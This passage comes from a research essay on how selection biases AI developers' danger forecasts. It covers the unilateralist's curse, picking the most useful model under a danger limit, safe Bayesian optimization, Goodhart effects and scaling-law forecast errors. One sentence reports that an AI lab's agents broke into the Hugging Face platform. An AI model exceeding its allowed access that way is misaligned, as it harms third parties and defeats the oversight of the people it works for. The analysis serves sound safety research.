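A developer can test a finished model again, so a decision to stop need not be final. But if it retests only the models that failed, each of them gets a second chance to be underestimated. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this kind of arrangement in the 1980s in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares organizations where any one unit can approve a project with organizations where every unit must. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones.

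*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the algebra for two reviewers. If each approves a project with probability p, at least one approves it with probability p(2 − p), and both do with probability p². The following figures use two forecasts with independent errors:

| Rule | Candidate at 56 wrongly passes | Candidate at 44 wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast below 50 | 16% | 16% |
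| Either of two below 50 | 29% | 3% |
| Both below 50 | 3% | 29% |

Neither two-forecast rule produces both fewer wrongful releases and fewer wrongful stops than the other. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off in committees of a fixed size, where requiring more members to agree reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections. The right balance depends on how harmful each error is. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, a developer should accept many wrongful stops.

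### Several developers judging the same kind of system

When several companies can build the same kind of system, approval by any one of them is enough for it to be built. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze a group of agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of the agents want what is best for everyone, and each acts if its own estimate of the action's value is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one agent is optimistic enough. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

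One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. The population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each agent's error is independent and has the same distribution. If a single agent wrongly acts with probability p, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Their main illustration uses an action whose true value is one standard deviation of error below zero. This matches a system with a true danger of 56 in the worked example, which each developer has a 16% chance of passing. The chance that at least one developer passes it is 29% with two developers, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

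This can happen even when every developer is careful and unbiased. The lowest of five independent forecasts is on average about 7 points too low, so for a system at 56 it averages 49, just under the threshold. Although the average forecast gets closer to the truth as more developers make forecasts, the lowest one, which determines whether anybody proceeds, gets further from it.

### When developers make the same mistakes

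The figure of 58% assumes that the five developers' errors are unrelated. But the developers use many of the same benchmarks, testing methods and scaling trends, so they probably share some of their errors. Arbuzov gives a formula for several gates with correlated errors, which splits each developer's error into a part that all the developers share and a part specific to that developer. For any given shared error, the decisions are independent, so the chance that nobody passes the system is easy to calculate. Averaging this chance over all possible shared errors gives the overall chance.

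The table applies this to five developers and a system at 56. Each developer still has a 16% chance of passing it. The last two columns show what would happen if the developers decided together, either by majority vote or by averaging their forecasts:

| Share of error variance in common | At least one passes it | A majority passes it | The average forecast passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 3% | 1% |
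| 25% | 50% | 7% | 6% |
| 50% | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| 90% | 26% | 15% | 15% |
| 100% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, since five developers who make nearly the same errors are little different from one. But the average number of developers that wrongly proceed is 0.8 in every row. When at least one wrongly proceeds, the average number that do is 1.4 if their errors are independent and 3.1 if they share 90% of their error variance. Correlation therefore reduces expected harm if most of the harm comes from the first release, but not if each additional release adds as much harm as the one before.

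Shared error makes averaging forecasts less useful. Averaging five forecasts cuts the chance of a wrongful pass from 16% to 1% if their errors are independent, but only to 10% if half of the error variance is shared. How much error real developers share is unknown, so it is hard to say how much they would gain from pooling their judgments.

### Proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. One of several ways they suggest to achieve this is for agents to share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time and doesn't resolve every disagreement. Sharing can also be dangerous if the evidence is about how to do something harmful.

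Agents who can't communicate can each set a stricter standard. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else acts, which happens when everyone else has judged the action harmful, so the agent can take this into account beforehand. In the paper's model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two agents is to act only if the estimated value is above 0.54. For four agents, the cutoff rises to 1. In the worked example, five independent developers would each have to lower their gate from 50 to about 45 to bring the group's chance of passing a system at 56 back to 16%.

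Agents can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to someone else. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, makes the group no more likely to make a mistake than one person, though nobody would accept such a rule. Bostrom and colleagues prefer laws, existing institutions and majority votes. In their five-agent calculations, which also assume independent errors, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value. As a precedent, they cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and who held to this until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

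Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite error, blocking too many safe systems. If all five developers had to agree, a safe system at 44 would get through only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

### Objections

The curse depends on agents acting on their own estimates without considering what the others' inaction implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents would consider it. Suppose five researchers are each deciding whether to write a risky paper, the paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher's impression is right 75% of the time. If one has a good impression and the other four decide not to write the paper because their impressions are bad, there is less than a 4% chance that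 the paper is good, so the fifth shouldn't write it either.

But if everyone reasons this way, nobody can learn anything from the others' silence, and the reason for staying silent disappears. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* resolves this with an equilibrium in which people act at random some of the time. With fifteen researchers, each one who has a good impression writes the paper about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong only 2% of the time. The rational strategy therefore helps much less than a vote, and it requires each developer to know roughly how many others are making the same decision and how good their judgment is.

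Another objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who acted alone have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a push toward it did some good. This defense is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the curse alone whether a particular field has too much unilateral action or too little.

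Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often already deals with the problem. Someone who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. The curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong gave future AI as an example of all three. AI has more rules now than in 2016, but a developer is still often the main judge of its own models.

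The model also leaves out competition. In its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the result could be less safe. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge all the leading developers' safety arguments, which would take the decision away from the most optimistic company. In September, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

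Competition can also let one developer's underestimate lead others to release dangerous systems, if developers take into account the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, as Anthropic's policy allows. Suppose four developers correctly hold back a system at 56, but a fifth underestimates the danger and releases one. The other four can then argue, without changing their forecasts, that their own systems would add little risk.

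## Choosing the most useful model under a limit on predicted danger

A developer usually wants the most useful model whose predicted danger is within the limit, rather than the one with the lowest predicted danger. Usefulness and danger often rise together because many skills contribute to both. For example, a model that is better at fixing failed laboratory procedures is more helpful to both vaccine researchers and weapon builders. When usefulness and danger rise together, the most useful candidate that passes tends to be the one whose danger the developer underestimated most.

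Suppose a developer has forecasts for five runs, listed here from least to most useful. The numbers are invented, and the limit is 50:

| Run | True danger | Forecast | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 45 | +3 | pass |
| B | 46 | 44 | −2 | pass |
| C | 51 | 47 | −4 | pass |
| D | 55 | 48 | −7 | pass |
| E | 58 | 59 | +1 | stop |

The developer stops E and chooses D, the most useful run left. D's true danger is 55, and its forecast was 7 points too low, the largest underestimate of the five. A developer that picked the run with the lowest forecast would have chosen B, whose true danger of 46 is under the limit.

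A large error like D's is to be expected, because every run that passes has a forecast below 50, so a more dangerous run needs a bigger underestimate to pass. In the worked example, the average underestimate among passing forecasts rises from 1.7 points at a true danger of 44 to 9.2 at 56 and 14.2 at 62. Runs at 62 seldom pass, but one that does will probably be the most useful of those that pass, which is the one the developer chooses.

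If usefulness were unrelated to danger, choosing the most useful of the four passing runs would be like choosing one at random. The average underestimate would be 2.5 points instead of 7, and the average true danger would be 48.5 instead of 55. The gate would still tend to pass runs whose danger was underestimated, but the developer's choice among them wouldn't increase the average underestimate.

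The gap grows with the number of candidates. This table uses the worked example with an average true danger of 50, and leaves out cases in which no candidate passes:

| Candidates | Underestimate, usefulness unrelated to danger | Underestimate, usefulness rises with danger | Chosen model over the limit, unrelated | Chosen model over the limit, rises with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 20% | 20% |
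| 4 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 20% | 37% |
| 16 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 20% | 82% |

Choosing the model with the lowest of sixteen forecasts would underestimate danger by a similar amount, 6.4 points, but the chosen model's true danger would average about 39, compared with about 53 when choosing the most useful candidate whose forecast is within the limit. As candidates are added, the chosen model becomes safer under the first rule and more dangerous under the second.

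These figures are an upper extreme, because they assume that the most useful candidate is always the most dangerous and that the developer ignores this. A developer could instead treat usefulness as evidence of danger. If danger rises fairly steadily from run to run, D's danger should be about halfway between that of C and E, whose forecasts are 47 and 59. That suggests a forecast of 53 for D instead of 48, and at 53 the developer would have stopped D.

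It is less clear how closely usefulness and danger are linked in real models. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a related trade-off in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The paper's upper bound on the shortfall in capability rises as training penalizes unsafe behavior more heavily. But this result is about how safely a model behaves, and a model that behaves safely can still have a dangerous ability.

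### Searching for good settings

A training run has many settings, such as the mix of data and the learning rate, and trying each combination is expensive. Bayesian optimization is a way to find good settings in few trials. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, explain it with a company that wants a cookie with fewer calories and can vary the ingredients and baking time. The method repeats three steps:

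1. Fit a statistical model to the results so far. This is usually a Gaussian process, which gives every untried setting a predicted score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and larger far from them.
2. Use a rule to rate how promising each untried setting is, and pick the highest-rated one.
3. Run that trial, add the result to the data and start again.

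A common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. For a score that should be high, such as usefulness, the formula is:

expected improvement = σ × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and z is the predicted score minus the best score so far, divided by σ. A setting can rate well because its predicted score is good or because that prediction is very uncertain, so the search explores uncertain settings as well as refining those that already work.

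The cookie company also wants at least 95% of tasters to like the result, which it can find out only by baking and testing. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, and Gelbart and colleagues handle such limits in the same way. They fit a second statistical model to the limited quantity and multiply:

constrained expected improvement = expected improvement × probability of meeting the limit

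The formula follows from giving zero credit to any result that breaks the limit. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) still uses it as the standard form.

Suppose the best model so far that meets the limit scores 70 for usefulness, and a developer is considering two new settings. The predictions have a standard deviation of 4 points for usefulness and 6 for danger:

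| Setting | Predicted usefulness | Predicted danger | Expected improvement | Chance of danger under 50 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 47 | 6.1 | 69% | 4.2 |
| Y | 72 | 36 | 2.8 | 99% | 2.8 |

The rule picks X, despite a 31% chance that X will exceed the limit. That may be fine if a failed trial does no harm. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes constrained optimization, where only the final choice has to meet the limit, from safe optimization, where every trial does. With dangerous capabilities, a trial over the limit leaves the developer with a dangerous model on its computers, even if the developer never releases the model.

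Trials that break the limit can be common. In one simulation by Gardner and colleagues, 14 of 30 trials broke it, mostly close to the best permitted setting or at one that looked good but was outside the limit. They also tuned a fast method for finding similar items in a dataset, requiring it to stay as accurate as the slow method. Across eight datasets, between 54% and 97% of trials broke the limit. In six of the eight, the share was higher than for settings chosen at random, although the search also found faster settings. Gardner and colleagues think this is because speed often improves right up to the point where accuracy fails, so the search has to explore settings near that point. A search for useful models would tend to test models near the danger limit for the same reason.

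### Where the curse gets in

If the statistical model is right, the optimizer's curse does not bias its predictions. A Gaussian process pulls a noisy result toward the value predicted from similar settings, and that correction holds whichever setting the search chooses. The curse becomes a problem when someone departs from the model's predictions or when the model is wrong.

The 2026 review advises against choosing the final setting by its raw test score, because when tests are noisy, the setting with the best score may not be the best one. It recommends choosing by the prediction that the statistical model makes after seeing all the data. The same applies to the danger limit. If a developer counts a setting as safe because its one danger test came out at 49, below the limit, the developer is again selecting settings whose danger was underestimated.

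The multiplication can also give the wrong value because it treats surprises in usefulness and surprises in danger as unrelated once the setting is fixed. If they come together, X breaks the limit in the same outcomes where it is much more useful than predicted. In the extreme case where the two surprises always match, X's value falls from 4.2 to 2.9, while Y's barely changes, from 2.8 to 2.7. The usual formula therefore overrates settings near the limit when usefulness and danger rise together.

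Overconfidence does more damage. Suppose the real uncertainty about X's danger is 6 points, but the statistical model estimates it as 1. The calculated chance that X meets the limit is then over 99%, when it should be 69%. A search over thousands of settings will tend to find useful ones that look safe because of this kind of error.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems where even a single bad trial is unacceptable. Their version keeps a reward above a minimum. For danger, the rule is the mirror image, in the form that *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses for quantities with a maximum:

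predicted danger + β × σ ≤ limit

The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound, and β sets how cautious the bound is. With β = 2, SafeOpt excludes X, which has a bound of 59 (47 + 12), and allows Y, which has a bound of 48 (36 + 12).

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the user already knows to be safe. After each trial, it recalculates which settings it can certify as safe. It then considers the certified settings that might be the best and those whose results might let it certify new neighbors, and tries the most uncertain of these. Because the certified region grows outward from the starting point, it may never reach the best safe setting overall if unsafe settings lie in between.

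Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. A standard search without the safety rule soon chose settings below the safety minimum, whereas SafeOpt explored much of the reachable safe region.

In theory, SafeOpt also protects against the optimizer's curse. An ordinary error bar is right most of the time for one setting chosen in advance, but SafeOpt's bounds have to hold for every setting and every round at once, with a probability the user chooses. If they do, no setting is underestimated by more than the bounds allow, so it doesn't matter which one the search picks.

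Bounds that strong are wide, and the value of β that the theory requires is hard to calculate. According to the 2026 review, most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. With normal errors and β = 2, the chance that a given setting's true danger exceeds its upper bound is 2.3%. But among a hundred settings with independent errors, there is a 90% chance that at least one exceeds its bound. If that setting is also unusually useful, a search for the most useful setting will tend to select it.

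### What happens when the uncertainty is wrong

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial problem, with random safe starting points and random noise. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. With the theoretically correct β and a permitted failure rate of 1%, it never tried an unsafe setting.

The correct β depends on the RKHS norm, which roughly measures how large and wiggly the unknown function is. When the experiment used the correct formula with a norm of 2.5, far below the true value, 1,338 runs broke the limit, although the guarantee allows at most 100.

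Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable upper limit on this norm from what they usually know. Guessing high isn't enough, because SafeOpt may be unable to certify anything new when the bounds are very wide. Users also can't find a good β by trial and error if every error is unacceptable.

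Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on two numbers supplied by the user instead of on the statistical model. These are the maximum error of each test and the maximum rate at which the measured quantity can change between settings. Suppose the danger limit is 50, a test puts a setting's danger at 40, the test can be off by at most 6 points, and danger can rise by at most 2 points for each step away from that setting. Every setting within two steps is then safe, because its danger is at most 40 + 6 + 4 = 50. The guarantee is absolute if both maximums are right. An engineer may know them from physics for a machine, but they would be hard to defend for an AI model whose abilities can jump with a small change in training. Normally distributed errors also have no maximum.

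*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the unknown norm from data and deliberately overestimates it. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead proposed adjusting β as results come in, because SafeOpt with any fixed guess at the norm has no formal guarantee in practice. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), β rises when the share of unsafe trials exceeds an agreed rate, which makes the search more cautious. This method needs some unsafe trials to occur and be detected. A developer whose tests underestimate danger would record few violations and might even become less cautious.

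Safety guarantees can also be weaker than they sound. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives a guarantee for each trial separately rather than for the whole search. If each trial had a 99% chance of being safe and failures were independent, a search of 100 trials would have a 63% chance of including at least one unsafe trial.

### Tuning language models

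Researchers already use Bayesian optimization on language models, mainly to save computing power. For *Data Mixture Optimization*, Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) trained 472 small models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text. They used the results to simulate a search that chooses the mixture, model size and length of training for each trial. This search found the best final model at least 2.6 times as fast as the methods they compared it with. Part of the gain came from using small models, which need less computing power, to predict how larger ones would perform, although the best mixture changed with model size.

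*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses a constrained search to tune the learning rate and another fine-tuning setting, weighing accuracy against how well a model's confidence matches its results. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) combines existing models into one and maps the trade-offs between their capabilities. Neither search includes a limit on dangerous capabilities. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also leaves safety out of the search, and warns that users must check the merged model before deployment. If a developer then checks models from most to least useful until one passes, it is doing what the developer with the five runs did.

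*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) puts a safety limit inside training, though without Bayesian optimization. At each step of fine-tuning, the method restricts how much safety may worsen relative to the original model, using a limit on probability instead of an average. In tests on three base models and three tasks with harmful training data, its harm was almost always at or near the lowest of the compared methods, with a modest loss of accuracy. However, the method judges safety on a fixed set of examples, so a model can come to meet the limit on those examples and still be less safe elsewhere. The paper suggests judging the model's own answers in future.

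### How search pressure interacts with the shape of errors

The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which require only selection. The curse as described so far is regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the true goal plus noise, so anyone who selects on the measure also selects on the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

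Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those used to check the measure, and the old relationship no longer holds. It is harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its range. A danger test could fail in the same way if its hardest questions were too easy for the newest models. A wide search makes this failure more likely because it can choose settings far from any that the developer used to check its forecasts. Shrinkage calculated from the old cases won't correct the resulting error.

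A lot depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed, but much more common when errors are heavy-tailed, in which case an extreme measurement may most likely be due to one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a cutoff and keeps raising it. If the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed enough, the accepted options keep getting better, without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than true quality, the accepted options end up no better on average than options chosen without any selection. With such errors, the models that pass an extremely strict danger gate would be no safer on average than models chosen without a gate.

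Selecting for a high score can even do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed, but when the errors have thick enough power-law tails, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, since light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, but it is little evidence about forecasts of danger. Their results on selection also assume that errors are independent of quality, which they think is probably not true of real errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without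 this assumption.

Danger forecasts could have occasional huge errors for a mundane reason, which is that tests sometimes break. Suppose the average true danger is 60 and everything is as in the worked example, except that a software fault makes 1% of forecasts a further 30 points too low. The developer doesn't know which ones:

| Highest forecast allowed | Average true danger of passing models, no faults | Average true danger, 1% faults | Passing models with a faulty forecast |
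|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 6% |
| 40 | 44.8 | 48.4 | 27% |
| 30 | 39.0 | 51.5 | 79% |

Tightening the gate would always make the passing models safer if no forecasts were faulty. With faulty forecasts in the mix, moving the gate from 40 to 30 makes the passing models more dangerous, because hardly any sound forecast is that low and most of the forecasts that still pass are faulty. Over this range, the errors have the same effect as heavy-tailed errors, although they are not strictly heavy-tailed. For example, a model with a forecast of 25 is probably more dangerous than one with a forecast of 45. The lower forecast has about an 80% chance of being faulty and an expected true danger of 53, compared with about 1% and about 51 for the higher forecast.

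## Where errors in predicted danger come from

The worked example assumes that the error in a forecast of danger has a standard deviation of 6 points. No developer appears to have published a real figure, but researchers have measured errors in some of the steps behind such a forecast. Before training a model, a developer can predict its loss from the planned computing power, then its benchmark scores from the loss, and then its dangerous capabilities from the benchmark scores. Predictions of loss can now be very accurate. The accuracy of benchmark predictions varies, and there is hardly any evidence on how well benchmark scores predict dangerous capabilities.

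### From computing power to loss

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It falls smoothly as models get bigger and train on more data, and researchers call a formula for this a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work with the most widely used version:

loss = ε + ζ ÷ p^ι + η ÷ d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and d is the amount of training data. No model's loss can fall below ε, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small models. The computing power a training run needs is proportional to p times d. If a developer chooses p and d to minimize the loss for a given amount of computing power, the loss above ε is a power law in computing power, with exponent −ικ ÷ (ι + κ).

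*Universal scaling law* (2026) gives the fitted law for a family of models from Microsoft AI:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C ÷ 10²²)^−0.177

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The loss is 1.124 at 10²² operations, 0.981 at 10²³ and 0.885 at 10²⁴. Each tenfold increase in C removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor.

Laws like this can stay accurate over long extrapolations. In 2026 Will Held and the Marin project released Delphi, a series of open models, and registered a forecast for the largest one in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 1/300 of the run's computing power and was within 0.2% of the final loss. *Universal scaling law* extrapolated 130-fold to Microsoft AI's largest model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and came within 0.3% of its loss. That fit included three early checkpoints from the large run, so a developer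 could make such a forecast only after training had started. Under the law above, a 0.3% error in loss at 10²⁴ operations is equivalent to misjudging the computing power by only about 8%.

The same data can also give much worse forecasts. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of seven large Delphi runs from the small ones. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats (units of loss) on average, while a plain scaling law fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149. The best method was off by only 0.009 on average, but it came after the runs had finished. Its error was also larger on the largest run (0.032) than on the runs closest in size to the small ones (0.005).

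A poorly chosen formula can cause larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a formula without the floor ε predicts a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Predicting too low a loss makes a model look more capable than it will be, so a developer who made this mistake would tend to overestimate the danger of every large model it plans.

Badly tuned small models can hide the law altogether. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size before keeping the best. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

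Small models need this much searching because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes too little, the losses it records will therefore be too high mainly for its smallest models, which could make the curve look steeper than it is. Lourie and colleagues disagree with earlier researchers who concluded that scaling laws based on such small models were unreliable, but they also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

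A whole industry can share an error of this kind. An influential 2020 paper concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data, and several developers then trained large models on too little data. A 2022 paper found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount how later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as how to count parameters, that matter most for small models.

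The error bars around a forecast may also be too narrow. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when a forecast goes beyond the range of the data. Part of the reason is that these intervals assume the formula is right. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) instead considers the range of viable fits to the same runs and searches for the highest loss that any of them predicts at the target size. A developer worried about danger would care most about the lowest predicted loss, because a lower loss usually means a more capable model.

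### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores often follow a simple curve:

score = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here x measures how badly the model predicts a chosen set of validation text, and a, b and c are constants for each task. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), checked how often this works on 46 tasks from a previous study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

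The choice of validation text can even reverse a comparison. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers used C4 text for validation. When they used programming code instead, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. Details of the test also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these problems, just as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and became routine.

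In 2022 researchers described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. Others replied in 2023 that some of these jumps disappear when the tasks are scored differently, which turned out to be true of some tasks but not all. Forecasters still have trouble predicting performance on hard tests because small models score near zero on them, which leaves no trend to extend.

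One way around this is to predict something that improves earlier than accuracy. Marin first forecasts the probability a model gives to the right answer, then converts it to accuracy with a curve fitted to other models. In the Delphi series, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the probabilities improve.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate. They used checkpoints from eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. To predict the largest model's success rate from computing power, they needed checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of its computing power. When they used the probability of a reference solution instead, the fitted constants stayed stable with checkpoints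 that used up to about 100,000 times less computing power than the largest model, but the predictions were about as accurate as those from the first method.

#### Hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a trend from small models by making the test easier. They might show the model part of a worked solution, or blend its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit one curve to all the scores. In its simplest form the curve is:

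accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The full version also has a floor and a ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast of a large model's score on the original test.

They tried this on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The largest model, trained with 10²³ operations, got 25.9% right. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted a score 13 points too low, about half the real one. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations improved the forecast by only a point. The hinted law, fitted only to the models up to 10²⁰, was within 3 points.

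Ordinary laws can also predict scores that are too high. For one family of models on a competition math test, the ordinary law based on the two smallest models predicted a score near 100%, but the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Chance variation between the small training runs added substantially to forecast error. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the smaller Delphi models three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. Their mean error across nine forecasts was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one seed for each size.

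They hope that such laws will help safety teams predict when models will acquire dangerous capabilities, but they haven't tried them on safety evaluations. One practical obstacle is that the method needs correct solutions, and a worked solution to a weapons problem is itself dangerous.

#### What further training can add

These forecasts mostly give an expected score, but a developer worried about danger also needs to know how good a model could become after more training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fit an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the finished models built with a given amount of initial computing power. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve for the hardest level of a mathematics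 benchmark reaches a score of 54%.

When the curve was fitted to older models and checked on newer ones, the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. Raw models were already close to it on a knowledge test, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

This approach is better than an average for predicting danger, because a careful attacker or a later update may get more out of a model than its first version shows. But the curve describes what developers have managed so far, and Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of training or architecture could push scores above it at the same computing power. Their checks over time also stayed within the older models' range of computing power, so they don't test extrapolation to larger models.

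### From benchmark scores to danger

Nobody has published a comparable curve relating benchmark scores to real danger. The outcome is much harder to observe, because no one can let a series of models help with real attacks and count the successes. Developers instead rely on proxy tasks, such as OpenAI's test questions about failed laboratory procedures.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true for a proxy task to show that a model is safe. Any model that can do the dangerous thing must also be able to do the task. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the task is weak evidence of safety. The testers must also have thought of all the relevant threats.

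Forecasts for future models need more assumptions. Many developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works if the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities and the gap is wide enough for a test to fall within it. If both depend on some third ability, they may appear together. Developers also have to track everything that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and know how these inputs affect capabilities.

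Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that many of these assumptions couldn't be justified, partly because there was no track record of accurate forecasts. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them before outside experts. Forecasts of loss and ordinary benchmark scores have since provided some of that record, but even an exact forecast of a benchmark score can be wrong about danger if the benchmark is a poor proxy for it.

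Suppose, using invented numbers, that the error measured in points of danger is 2 from forecasting the loss, 4 from turning loss into benchmark scores and 4 from turning benchmark scores into danger. If these errors are unrelated, their variances add to 4 + 16 + 16 = 36, which gives the total error of 6 points used in the worked example. Halving the error in the loss forecast would reduce the total only to 5.7 points, while halving the error in the step from benchmarks to danger would reduce it to 4.9. Accurate forecasts of loss may therefore do little to improve forecasts of danger.

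### Forecasting rare behavior

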